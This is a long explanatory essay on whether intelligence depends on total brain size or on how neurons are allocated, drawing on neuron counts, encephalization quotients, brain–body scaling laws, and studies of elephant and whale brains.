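# Does intelligence require more brain or a different allocation of it?

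## What is meant by more brain, by a different allocation, and by intelligence?

Biologists study the relation between brain size and intelligence by comparing species, and psychologists study it by comparing people. Engineers face a similar question when they choose between enlarging an artificial neural network and using the same computing resources differently. Brain size alone doesn't easily explain human intelligence, because some animals have much larger brains than humans but don't do mathematics. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kg. An elephant's weighs two to three times as much, and the brains of several whales and dolphins weigh four to six times as much, according to a chapter in Striedter, Avise and Ayala's *In the Light of Evolution* (2013).

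One reply is that a huge body takes a lot of brain to run, so a whale has less to spare for thinking than its brain size suggests. Another is that a large brain may have fewer nerve cells than its size implies, or connect them less effectively. We have to decide what "more brain" means before we can judge between these replies, because the answer depends heavily on what we count.

### The parts of a brain

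A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when enough signals arrive together, sends a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre. It passes signals to other cells through contacts called synapses. Animals learn largely by changing the strength of these synapses.

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of a mammal's forebrain, mostly between 2 and 4 mm thick in humans. This grey matter holds the cell bodies of neurons, and the white matter beneath it links distant regions. The counterpart in birds is the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which does not form a layered sheet of the mammalian kind. Sensory areas of the cortex receive input from the eyes, ears or skin, and motor areas send out commands for movement. The rest, called association cortex, combines information from several sources, and most people who look for a seat of thought in the brain look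 there.

The cerebellum sits at the back of the head, and its surface is thinner and more tightly folded than the cortex. It times and corrects movements, and also takes part in language, emotion and other processing. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and keeps breathing and heartbeat going. Deeper structures lie between the brainstem and the cortex, such as the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and the basal ganglia, which help select actions. Studies that count cells usually group these structures with the brainstem as the "rest of brain".

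### How many neurons?

For years textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel recounts in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that she and a colleague asked senior neuroscientists where the number came from, and none could cite an original source. Her laboratory then counted the neurons by grinding brain tissue into a uniform soup of loose cell nuclei, counting the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, and using a stain that attaches to neurons to find what fraction of the nuclei were neuronal. They found about 86 billion neurons, with 16 billion in the cortex, 69 billion in the cerebellum, and under a billion in the rest of the brain.

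The estimate of 86 billion neurons comes from four brains, all male. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four such counts give a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the male average. A second team used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with the most neurons in the two lightest brains. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure, citing the difficulty of post-mortem work, but also recommended caution in using it. Estimates for the cortex are no more certain. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of roughly 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. These estimates are precise enough to compare species that differ by a factor of three or ten, but are of little use for comparing one person with another.

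"More brain" would be ambiguous even if neuron counts were exact, because a heavier brain can have fewer neurons. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75 g brain with 1.6 billion neurons, while the capuchin monkey has a 52 g brain with 3.7 billion.

### What counts as a share

The same difficulty is worse for shares. The table below divides the human brain in five ways. The last two rows compare only the cortex and the cerebellum.

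| Measure | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellum | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Neurons | 19% | 80% | about 1% |
| Glucose use | about 48% | about 12% | about 40% |
| Synapses | about 88–97% | about 3–12% | – |
| Folded surface | 56% | 44% | – |

The cortex accounts for most of the brain's mass, though nearly half of that is white matter, the fibres that connect neurons. Its grey matter alone makes up 42% of the brain, according to BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons because it consists almost entirely of tiny, densely packed granule cells.

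Measuring the brain's allocation by energy use gives a third picture. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy but makes up 2% of its mass. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates and found that an average cortical neuron uses nearly twenty times as much glucose as a cerebellar one. By its estimates, the human cortex uses 240 of the brain's 498 micromoles of glucose a minute. Multiplying its figure for glucose use per cerebellar neuron by 69 billion neurons gives about 60 micromoles a minute for the cerebellum. The rest goes to the white matter and the deeper structures.

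Nobody seems to have directly counted the synapses in both the cortex and the cerebellum, but a rough estimate is possible. *Aging and the human neocortex* puts the cortex at about 150 trillion, although AI Impacts, in *Scale of the Human Brain*, also lists a published figure of 60 trillion. In the cerebellum, most synapses are on the Purkinje cells, the large cells that carry the output of its surface. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* estimates that humans have some 15 million of these cells, and Masoli, Rizza and colleagues (2025), in *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells*, give each one 300,000 to 500,000 synapses, for a total of 4.5 to 7.5 trillion. The granule cells, with only four or five excitatory inputs each, add about 0.3 trillion. The cerebellum therefore has four-fifths of the neurons but perhaps a twentieth of the synapses,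 though this share is probably somewhat too low because the sum omits the cerebellum's inhibitory cells.

The cerebellum is closer in size to the cortex, however, when measured by surface area. In *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area of the neocortex*, Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues (2020) scanned one woman's cerebellum in enough detail to unfold every crease on a computer. Its surface area was 1,590 square centimetres, compared with roughly 2,040 for a typical woman's cortex, although the cerebellum has only an eighth of the volume.

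Within the cortex, too, a region's share of the neurons can differ from its share of the grey matter. In *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013), Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues studied one hemisphere from a 65-year-old woman. The region at the back, which includes the main visual area, held 33% of the neurons in 23% of the grey matter. The prefrontal region, which people often credit with planning and reasoning, held under 8% of the neurons in 10% of the grey matter.

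Whether evolution "gave more of the brain" to the cortex depends on the measure. The cortex makes up 42% of a mouse's brain mass and 82% of a human's, but it holds between 13 and 28% of the brain's neurons in most of the species that Herculano-Houzel reviewed, and that fraction does not rise with the cortex's share of mass. Mass is the weakest of these measures because it combines cell bodies with wiring, whose bulk depends on distance. Neuron or synapse counts suit arguments about computing power, and energy use suits arguments about how much brain tissue an animal can sustain.

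None of the five measures isolates the share of the brain devoted to thought. Association cortex is a common stand-in, but it leaves out whatever the cerebellum contributes. Sereno and colleagues suggest that parts of the human cerebellum may now coordinate "conceptual movements", such as mentally rearranging a plan. A region can also serve perception at one moment and reasoning the next. Some researchers hold that thought is inseparable from movement, in which case there is no separate share to measure.

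### Three views

The size view is that intelligence depends mainly on the total amount of neural resource. Herculano-Houzel defends a version in which that resource is the absolute number of neurons, regardless of body size. She adds that ability may rise faster than neuron number because neurons work in combination. If the view is right, animals with more neurons should generally think better, and redistributing a fixed number should change little. Its defenders still have to specify which neurons count. The African elephant has about 257 billion, three times the human total, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. Anyone who answers that only forebrain neurons matter is making a claim about allocation as well as size.

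On the allocation view, intelligence depends mainly on how much of the brain is left for, or given to, thought. The psychologist Harry Jerison developed the classic version of this view. He argued that a body of a given size needs a certain mass of brain to run it, and that any brain mass beyond this is available for flexible behaviour. The usual measure of this surplus is the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body mass. Humans have an EQ of about 7 compared with mammals in general and about 3 compared with other primates. If Jerison was right, the smaller of two animals with brains of equal mass should be more intelligent. By extension, a brain that has fewer bodily or sensory functions to perform should have more capacity left for thought.

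The organisation view is that wiring and learning rules matter more than the brain's size or proportions. If so, some brains should match in size and proportions but differ in ability. *Beyond Brain Size*, by Logan, Avin and colleagues, describes roughly such a case. Researchers gave mice the human version of FOXP2, a protein that humans need for normal language development. Certain cells in the basal ganglia developed differently, and the mice did better on some learning tasks, though the size and shape of their brains stayed much the same. Logan and colleagues also draw an analogy with machine learning, where a better algorithm on the same hardware may bring larger gains than extra hardware does. The analogy shows that performance can differ when size does not, but not how far this is true of animals.

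Suppose brain A has 100 billion neurons and uses 30% of them for thought, while brain B has 60 billion and uses 50%. If intelligence depends on total size, A should be more intelligent. If it depends on the fraction of neurons used for thought, B should be. If it depends on the number left over for thought, they should be equal, because each has 30 billion. The allocation view covers both the fraction and the number, and people often switch between the two when arguing about it. If B's wiring also got a fifth more out of each neuron, B would have the advantage, but counting neurons would not reveal the reason.

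If *N* is the number of neurons, *f* the fraction given to thought and *e* the work each neuron does, the resource for thought is *N* × *f* × *e*. The formula is only illustrative, since nobody has measured *f* or *e* for a whole brain, but it shows why the views can combine and why they are hard to test separately. Suppose A has 100 billion neurons, of which A's body always needs 70 billion, and A's brain grows by 10 billion. The total rises by 10%, but the number left for thought rises by a third, from 30 to 40 billion, and the fraction rises from 30% to 36%. Growth has changed the allocation even though no existing neuron was reassigned. The dispute is therefore over which factor explains most of the difference in a given comparison, and the answer may differ between comparisons. Among people, for example, *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter* reports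 that larger brains and sparser branching of neurons were both associated with higher test scores in two separate samples.

### Measuring intelligence

People who do better than average on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do better on others, such as puzzles or memory for digits. Psychologists use statistical analysis to extract the factor that these scores share, which they call *g*, for general intelligence. An IQ score estimates a person's standing relative to other people of the same age. Matrix-reasoning tests, in which a person chooses the missing piece of a grid of patterns, are a popular shortcut. Performance on even very simple tasks is related to IQ. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* cites a regression coefficient of 0.447 for predicting IQ from reaction times, which hints that speed is part of what the test scores share.

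*g* describes differences among people who can all follow the instructions, so comparing species requires other tools. One is a battery of tasks, such as finding hidden food or unlearning a rule that no longer works. Researchers give the battery to several species and check whether those that do well on one task also do well on the rest. If they do, there is some reason to speak of general intelligence across species, meaning ability that shows across many different tasks. A weak score is hard to interpret, though, because the animal may have been frightened, not hungry, or physically unsuited to the apparatus.

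The other tool is a tally of innovations. For birds, researchers count published reports of a species eating a new food or feeding in a new way, and treat the total as a sign of flexibility. When Logan tried this on New Caledonian crows, it was unclear whether using the same technique with a different material counted as one innovation or two. Many of the behaviours recorded as innovations were common among the crows and new only to the people watching. Logan and colleagues add that these tallies are not predictably related to brain size or to results from direct tests of flexibility. This is a serious problem because much of the literature linking big brains to clever behaviour relies on such proxies.

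Besides finding fault with the measures, researchers dispute whether a single scale of intelligence exists at all. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Logan and colleagues use this definition to show how much a laboratory test can miss, since the experimenter has to know the animal's goals and sample the environments it faces. Wild rooks, for instance, are not known to use tools, but captive rooks use them with great skill. In the jumping spider *Portia orientalis*, a population that hunts varied prey solves problems better than one with a narrow diet. The review *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* concludes that no species is uniformly "more intelligent" than the rest.

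This objection is a strong one against ranking a crow above a dolphin. It is weaker where one species outperforms another on nearly every task tried, as macaques seem to do against cows, although Herculano-Houzel admits that even this evidence is anecdotal. She also warns against applying a rule about species to individuals. Brain size varies about 100,000-fold across mammals but only 10 to 50% within a species, and the two kinds of variation probably have different causes. Neuron number could be linked to ability across monkeys and apes without predicting which of two people will do better on a test.

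## Does a larger body need a larger brain to run it?

Jerison's version of the allocation view assumes that a larger body needs a larger brain to run it. Larger animals certainly have larger brains. Mammalian brains range from under 0.1 g in the Etruscan shrew to more than 9 kg in some whales, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, and most of that variation follows body mass. It is much less clear that larger bodies need the extra brain tissue.

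### The power law and Jerison's quotient

Brain mass rises more slowly than body mass, so small animals have the highest brain-to-body ratios. A shrew's brain makes up about 10% of its body mass, compared with 1.86% for a man's and 0.4% for a chimpanzee's, according to *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*. Biologists stopped using the plain ratio because it would rank shrews as cleverer than people.

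Researchers usually describe the relation between brain and body mass with a power law: brain mass = *a* × (body mass)^*b*. The exponent *b* sets how fast brain mass rises with body mass. If *b* is 2/3, doubling body mass multiplies brain mass by about 1.6, and multiplying body mass by 1,000 multiplies brain mass by 100. Changing the constant *a* scales brain mass by the same factor at every body size. Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line, log(brain mass) = log(*a*) + *b* × log(body mass), so researchers plot both masses on logarithmic scales, fit a line and read off its slope as *b*.

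Researchers usually favour one of two values for *b*. If brain mass follows the body's surface area, *b* should be 2/3, because area grows with the square of length and mass with the cube. If it follows the body's energy supply, *b* should be nearer 3/4. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) describe a long and unsettled debate between the two in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*.

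Jerison used an exponent of 2/3 and estimated a mammal's expected brain mass as 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3), with both masses in grams. For a 65 kg human, 65,000^(2/3) is about 1,617, which gives an expected brain mass of 194 g. The actual brain weighs about 1,350 g, so the ratio of actual to expected mass, called the encephalization quotient (EQ), is almost exactly 7.

Jerison's argument, however, is about a surplus, which is calculated by subtracting expected brain size from actual brain size rather than dividing actual by expected. Subtraction and division can rank animals in opposite orders. This invented example uses the body masses for which Jerison's formula gives the expected brain sizes shown.

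| | Animal A | Animal B |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 8.5 kg | 760 kg |
| Expected brain | 50 g | 1,000 g |
| Actual brain | 100 g | 1,300 g |
| EQ (actual ÷ expected) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Surplus (actual − expected) | 50 g | 300 g |

A has the higher EQ, but B has six times the surplus. EQ tracks the fraction of the brain left for thought, 1 − 1/EQ, which is half of A's brain and 23% of B's. The surplus is the amount left. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* makes the related point that a higher EQ ought to matter more in a larger brain. At an EQ of 2, the surplus equals the expected brain mass, so an animal with an expected brain mass of 5 g has 5 g left, and one with an expected brain mass of 500 g has 500 g left.

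The formula gives the typical brain size for a mammal of a given body size, including whatever the typical mammal uses for learning and solving problems. Both calculations assume that all of this is needed to run the body, which would leave a mammal with an EQ of exactly 1 nothing to think with. To know how much brain is needed to run a larger body, we have to look at what that body requires of it.

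### What a larger body requires

Motor neurons carry commands to muscle fibres, and a bigger animal has far more muscle. *What Determines Motor Neuron Number?* (2012) reports counts of the motor neurons that drive the face in 22 species of marsupial. The number rose with body mass, but with an exponent of only 0.184, close to the value for primates. A species with twice the body mass of another had about 14% more of these neurons. Similarly, in developing birds and amphibians, when the muscle served by a group of spinal motor neurons doubles in size, 15 to 20% more of those neurons survive.

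The likely reason is that one motor neuron drives a whole bundle of muscle fibres, called a motor unit, and larger animals may have larger units. Adding fibres to a unit makes its pull stronger without adding a command. The face is only one set of muscles, so the exponent for legs could be different. How an animal uses its muscles also matters. Dobson and Sherwood (2011), in *Mosaic Evolution of Brainstem Motor Nuclei in Catarrhine Primates*, report that among Old World monkeys and apes, the volume of the brainstem cluster that drives the face evolved together with social group size, which fits the cluster's role in facial expressions.

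A cluster of motor neurons can also become bulkier without gaining cells. In a thesis on birds, Cunha (2021) found that the clusters that move the eyes differ in volume between groups of species because their neurons differ in size, not number. The review *Are bigger brains better?* (2009) argues that large animals generally need larger neurons for basic biophysical reasons. For example, a longer fibre must usually be thicker for its signals to arrive in time. So a larger body may need a heavier brain, but some of the extra weight comes from bulkier cells and adds nothing to the brain's capacity to process information.

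Jerison's argument is stronger for skin. Skin area rises roughly as body mass to the power 2/3, so if touch receptors kept the same spacing, an animal a thousand times heavier would have a hundred times as many. But this is a geometric estimate rather than a count of receptors, and the spacing need not stay the same. An elephant may not need to locate a touch on its flank as precisely as a mouse does. Similarly, a larger eye forms a larger image and has room for more receptors, which an animal can use to see finer detail. In both cases the extra neurons would improve perception, but a larger body doesn't require them. *Are bigger brains better?* likewise interprets much of the extra tissue in large brains as repeated copies of existing circuits, which add precision, parallel processing and storage but probably few new kinds of behaviour.

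The brain also regulates breathing, heartbeat, temperature and digestion. Jerison called the whole effect of body size on the brain the "somatic factor", and Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, notes in its support that larger mammals have larger spinal cords. The spinal cord and brainstem are the parts of the nervous system most directly tied to running the body. If the cortex grew only to serve them, we might expect it to gain neurons in step with them. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* compares the cortex with the brainstem and deeper structures together, and shows that they do gain neurons in step in rodents and several other groups. In primates and in even-toed hoofed mammals, such as pigs and antelopes, the cortex gains neurons faster. A good part of the extra cortex in a large monkey therefore has no counterpart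 in the regions that run the body.

### Elephants' legs and dinosaurs' brains

In the blog post *Neurons And Intelligence*, Scott Alexander asks why an elephant should need a brain thousands of times larger than a mouse's to move its limbs, when both animals have the same number of limbs and the limbs work on about the same mechanical principles. He adds that dinosaurs did fine with tiny brains.

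The fossil evidence mostly supports the view that a large body can manage with a small brain. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, point out that some lineages of two-legged, mostly predatory dinosaurs kept small brains with an ancestral reptilian shape for about 150 million years. The brain of one of them, *Majungasaurus*, was probably organised much like a living crocodile's. Several lines of evidence suggest that these dinosaurs were warm-blooded, so a slow, cold-blooded life can't explain how they managed with such small brains. Their exact brain sizes are uncertain because a dinosaur's brain did not fill its braincase, and researchers dispute how clever the animals were. But they walked, hunted and bred at body sizes that no land predator has today.

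A defender of Jerison could reply that a mammal moves in more varied ways than *Majungasaurus* did, and that finer control takes more brain. That may be true, but it changes the claim, because the amount of brain needed would then depend on how the animal lives as well as how much it weighs. Dinosaurs show that a large body can run on little brain, but not how much brain an elephant uses to run its own.

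### Need or affordability?

The best recent evidence that larger bodies need larger brains comes from counts of neurons, which, unlike brain size, aren't inflated by bulkier cells. Using regressions that allow for shared ancestry, Caspar and colleagues found that body mass explains 78 to 82% of the variation in the number of forebrain neurons among mammals and around 90% among primates. It explains 60% among birds, but about 88% for parrots and songbirds alone. Even humans and ravens have about as many forebrain neurons as body mass predicts for their own groups.

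These relationships are strong, but because the regressions use logarithms, two animals of the same weight can still differ widely in neuron count, more than the percentages suggest. Suppose neuron counts across mammals typically differ from the average by a factor of ten. If body mass explains 80% of the variation, they would still typically differ from what body mass predicts by a factor of 2.8.

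Caspar and colleagues argue that the pattern would be puzzling if larger bodies did not require at least somewhat more neurons. They also cite the southern elephant seal, whose males weigh several times as much as females. The average male brain weighs 1,431 g and the average female brain 899 g, yet males have no obvious need to be so much more intelligent.

But a large animal may have more neurons because it can feed them. *Scaling the human niche* (Hamilton, 2025) gives the standard result that a mammal's resting energy use rises as body mass to the power 3/4, so an animal ten times heavier uses only about 5.6 times as much energy. If the brain gets a constant fraction of that energy, and each neuron uses about the same amount, the number of neurons could also rise with an exponent of 3/4, even if the body needed none of them. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports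 that the number of neurons in the whole brain rises with an exponent of 0.78 across 11 primates and 0.49 across 8 carnivorans, the order that includes cats, dogs and bears. The next table shows what each exponent would mean for an animal a thousand times heavier than another.

| Quantity | Exponent | Increase for a body 1,000 times heavier |
|---|---|---|
| Facial motor neurons, marsupials | 0.18 | 3.6 times |
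| Brain neurons, carnivorans | 0.49 | 30 times |
| Jerison's expected brain mass | 0.67 | 100 times |
| Resting energy use, mammals | 0.75 | 180 times |
| Brain neurons, primates | 0.78 | 210 times |

As primates get larger, their number of brain neurons increases about as fast as their energy supply and much faster than their number of motor neurons. This suggests that larger primates have more brain neurons mainly because they can fuel them, rather than because they need them to run a larger body. However, motor neurons are only the last link in the control of movement, and the circuits that plan it might grow faster.

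Venditti and colleagues found that resting energy use helped to predict brain mass in 572 mammals even after they had accounted for body mass. At the same weight, animals that burn more energy tend to have larger brains. One older hypothesis holds that primates first evolved larger bodies, which need less energy per unit of weight, and that this freed energy for larger brains later. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, 2026) finds such a delay between body and brain growth, while Venditti and colleagues think the mammal data can be explained without one. Even in Dunbar's analysis, spare energy is only a partial explanation, because brains grew beyond the size that body mass predicts in species that relied on living in large groups for protection and ate more fruit.

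If a larger body strictly needs more neurons to run it, neuron counts should rise wherever bodies get bigger. The idea that a larger body can supply energy for more neurons doesn't make that prediction. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons* reports that in carnivorans, brain mass, cortical mass and the number of neurons in the whole brain all rise with body mass, but the number of neurons in the cortex does not. A brown bear's cortex is about ten times the size of a cat's but has roughly the same number of neurons, about 250 million, according to Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles*. A golden retriever's has 623 million. Caspar and colleagues write that they know of no group in which body mass fails to predict neuron counts strongly, but the carnivoran cortex seems to be an exception, though the evidence covers only eight species. The bear is also a problem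 for the energy explanation, since it has a large energy supply but not many cortical neurons.

Comparing individuals of one species is another test, because they share a way of life. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* found no reliable correlation among mice between body mass and the number of neurons in either the brain or the spinal cord. Mice differ little in size, however. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) covers a much wider range, with measurements from 376 vertebrate species. The slope of brain size against body size averaged 0.41 within a species, compared with 0.59 across species. In many species it was close to zero, so a larger individual often needs little or no extra brain.

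The evidence suggests that larger bodies have larger brains partly because they have bulkier cells and a larger energy supply, and that the number of neurons a body strictly needs rises slowly with body mass. This counts against EQ, which assumes that a body needs all of the brain mass expected for its size.

### Where EQ fails

EQ also does poorly at its main purpose, predicting how clever an animal is. *A Comparative Perspective* points out that capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than gorillas, though gorillas appear to be more capable. Alexander makes the same objection using capuchins and chimpanzees. In 2007, Deaner and colleagues systematically compared measures and found that overall brain size predicted cognitive ability across non-human primates better than EQ did. The later review *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* reports that primate studies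 consistently find the best predictors to be absolute brain size and the neocortex ratio, which compares the neocortex (nearly all of the cortex) with the rest of the brain. The primate evidence therefore counts against correcting for body size, but not against the idea that shares of the brain matter, since the neocortex ratio is itself a measure of allocation.

One problem with EQ is that it changes whenever body size does. If everybody's weight doubled from 65 to 130 kg and their brains stayed the same, the human EQ would drop from 7 to 4.4. Similar changes have happened repeatedly in evolution. *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 1,400 living and extinct species and found 30 groupings, called grades, whose brain–body lines differ in slope or height. Slopes ran from 0.23 in seals, sea lions and great apes to 1.10 in hominins,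 the human branch of the family tree. Changes in body size drove many of the shifts between grades. Seals and sea lions have low EQs mainly because their bodies diversified in the water, not because evolution selected for smaller brains. In early toothed whales, relative brain size rose even though their brains shrank, because their bodies shrank faster.

Whether humans look exceptional can depend on the choice of line. The great-ape line of Smaers and colleagues predicts a brain of about 430 g for a 65 kg body, and the human brain is three times that size. On the neuron line that Caspar and colleagues fitted to primates as a whole, humans are unremarkable. For fossils, body mass is also an estimate. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, found that inconsistent methods of estimating body mass had produced a spurious pattern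 in the EQs of early whales.

A high EQ also doesn't show which parts of the brain are large. Polar bears and California sea lions have similar body masses, and the polar bear's brain is twice as big. Yet the ratio of tissue associated with higher cognition to tissue associated with basic bodily and sensory functions is 3.6 times as high in the sea lion. Smaers and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has tested polar bears' cognition, so we can't say that the sea lion is cleverer. But if EQ is meant to estimate how much brain is left for thought, it ranks these two species in the wrong order.

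Venditti and colleagues think the relation between brain and body size is curved even on logarithmic scales. Across 1,504 mammals they found a single curve that flattens as bodies get bigger, so that brain size changes about 44% less per unit of body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. The curve fitted better than a model with a separate line for each order of mammals. If they are right, much of the variation in slopes that other researchers found comes from fitting straight lines to different parts of one curve. They didn't compare the curve with the 30 grades of Smaers and colleagues, so their result doesn't fully settle which description is better. Either one rules out the universal straight line that Jerison's EQ requires.

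Nobody yet knows why the relation curves. Neither differences in energy use nor a measure of how efficiently the brain is connected explains it. Baker and colleagues found the same curve across 4,679 species, from insects to whales. They traced it to the slopes within species, which are shallower in larger animals for reasons that are still unknown.

The curve matters most for the biggest animals. A straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg for the sperm whale, whose actual brain, at 7.8 kg, is about a third smaller. The curve predicts about 7 kg, slightly less than the whale has. If motor neurons are a good guide, moving a whale's muscles also takes up much less of its brain than Jerison's formula implies. The work of running a large body is therefore a weak explanation for why a brain more than five times the mass of a human one doesn't do more.

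## Why do elephants and whales, with larger brains, not outthink humans?

If running a large body doesn't use up the extra tissue in an elephant's or a whale's brain, that tissue may contain fewer neurons than its size suggests. This is true of the elephant's cerebral cortex, but not of its whole brain. For whales, published counts of cortical neurons differ at least fourfold, depending on the counting method.

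### Two ways of counting neurons

Every neuron count for a large brain is an estimate from a sample, because nobody can count billions of cells one by one. In stereology, researchers slice the brain, choose evenly spaced sites from a random starting point, and count the neurons inside small frames under a microscope. They then multiply the density of neurons by the volume of the whole region. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues used this method on ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014). They found an average of 30.9 million neurons per cubic centimetre of cortex and an average cortical volume of 1,209 cubic centimetres, which gives about 37 billion neurons. They counted about 198 neurons in each animal, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million.

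Stereology gives inaccurate cell counts if the sampled spots don't represent a large and uneven structure, or if researchers count the same cell in two neighbouring slices, as *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* explains.

Herculano-Houzel's laboratory used the other method, the isotropic fractionator, on human brains. It dissolves the tissue into a uniform soup, so an uneven spread of neurons doesn't affect the count. But grinding can break nuclei, which makes the total too low, and telling neurons from other cells depends entirely on the stain. Some kinds of neuron don't take up the stain, though *Dogs Have the Most Neurons* treats them as too few to matter. *Total Number Is Important*, a review that favours stereology, objects that researchers must cut out a region accurately before dissolving it, and that dissolving destroys all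 information about how the cells were arranged.

*Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* applied both methods to the visual cortex of one chimpanzee and got similar results. But an elephant's brain has about ten times the mass of a chimpanzee's, and agreement on a small region doesn't guarantee agreement on an elephant's whole cortex.

### The elephant's neurons are mostly in its cerebellum

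Herculano-Houzel and colleagues cut the right half of one adult male African elephant's brain into 381 pieces, counted the cells in each with the isotropic fractionator, and doubled the result. The table compares their figures with those for humans and for a northern minke whale. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) counted the whale's brain cells in the same way in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*.

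| | Human | African elephant | Northern minke whale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1.5 kg | 4.6 kg | 2.7 kg |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | 5.6 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 69 billion | 251 billion | 54 billion |
| Neurons in the rest of the brain | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion | 0.09 billion |
| Cerebellar neurons per cortical neuron | 4 | 45 | 17 |
| Neurons per mg of cortical grey matter | 21,450 | 3,661 | 2,367 |

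The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has about a third as many neurons, because its neurons are much larger and further apart. In most groups of mammals, neurons get bigger as the cortex gains more of them, so its mass grows faster than its number of neurons. This happens much less in primates. A cortex of about 2 kg, the size of the minke whale's, would have 36 billion neurons if it followed the primate pattern and 3.4 billion if it followed the pattern for other mammals.

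Neuron counts at the bottom of the brain give further reason to doubt that large bodies need many neurons to run them. The elephant's brainstem and deeper structures weigh nearly five times as much as a human's but have about the same number of neurons. The minke whale, which averages almost 7 tonnes, has about an eighth as many in these structures. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that whales need so few because they have lost their limbs.

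The count of 5.6 billion neurons in the elephant cortex comes from half of one brain, which is weak evidence for a whole species, but an older estimate supports it. In 1987 Haug multiplied the density of neurons in slices of elephant cortex by the volume of the cortex and got 7 to 8 billion. This is somewhat higher, but still only half the human number.

It is less clear how the elephant uses its cerebellum. Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one. At that ratio the elephant would have about 24 billion cerebellar neurons, but it has some 227 billion more. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues speculate that the extra neurons handle the trunk, which has a very sensitive tip and no bones or joints to limit how it bends. They doubted that the surplus is explained by infrasound, the calls elephants make at pitches too low for humans to hear, because echolocating bats also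 rely on unusual sounds and have no such surplus.

The minke whale has a smaller surplus of cerebellar neurons and no trunk. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues therefore return to infrasound as a possible explanation for the surplus in both whales and elephants, though they urge caution because of the bats. A high ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons can also arise without a cerebellar surplus. The brown bear has 37 cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, mainly because its cortex has so few.

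### How many neurons does a whale's cortex have?

Herculano-Houzel argues that humans owe their abilities to having more cortical neurons than any other animal. Estimates for some whales seemed to refute her. Using stereology, Eriksen and Pakkenberg (2007), in *Total neocortical cell number in the mysticete brain*, estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons. The pilot whale's count was 37 billion, about twice the human number. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, concluded that the killer whale has more cortical neurons than any other mammal. Mortensen and colleagues argued that if the number of cortical neurons sets an animal's ability, the pilot whale should be cognitively superior to humans. They acknowledged that nobody knows what pilot whales can do, so their objection rests on the reasonable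 assumption that pilot whales are not cleverer than people.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the minke whale figure with the isotropic fractionator. They obtained a brain within an hour of the animal's death during the Icelandic whaling season and divided the cortex of its right half into 148 blocks. They doubled their counts from the right half to estimate 57.5 billion neurons in the whole brain, including 3.2 billion in the cortex and 54.2 billion in the cerebellum. The cerebellum held 94% of the neurons but made up only 15.5% of the brain's mass.

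The cortical count was a quarter of the earlier one and close to what the team had expected. Whales share an ancestor with even-toed hoofed mammals. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* counted neurons in that group and had already predicted that whales would follow the same pattern. The next table compares the published counts with the counts this pattern predicts from brain mass. For the long-finned pilot whale, the prediction applies Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues' equation to the average brain mass of Mortensen and colleagues' ten animals.

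| Cortical neurons, billions | Counted in slices | Isotropic fractionator | Predicted from hoofed mammals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | 12.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37.2 | – | 3.5 |
| Short-finned pilot whale | – | 11.8 (doubtful) | 3.0 |
| Killer whale | 43.1 | – | 4.7 |

After the new count appeared, Caspar and colleagues withdrew one of their arguments. They had cited whales as animals with more cortical neurons than humans but no greater ability, and they now accept that those counts may have been far too high. For other reasons, they still regard neuron counts as a noisy guide to cognition.

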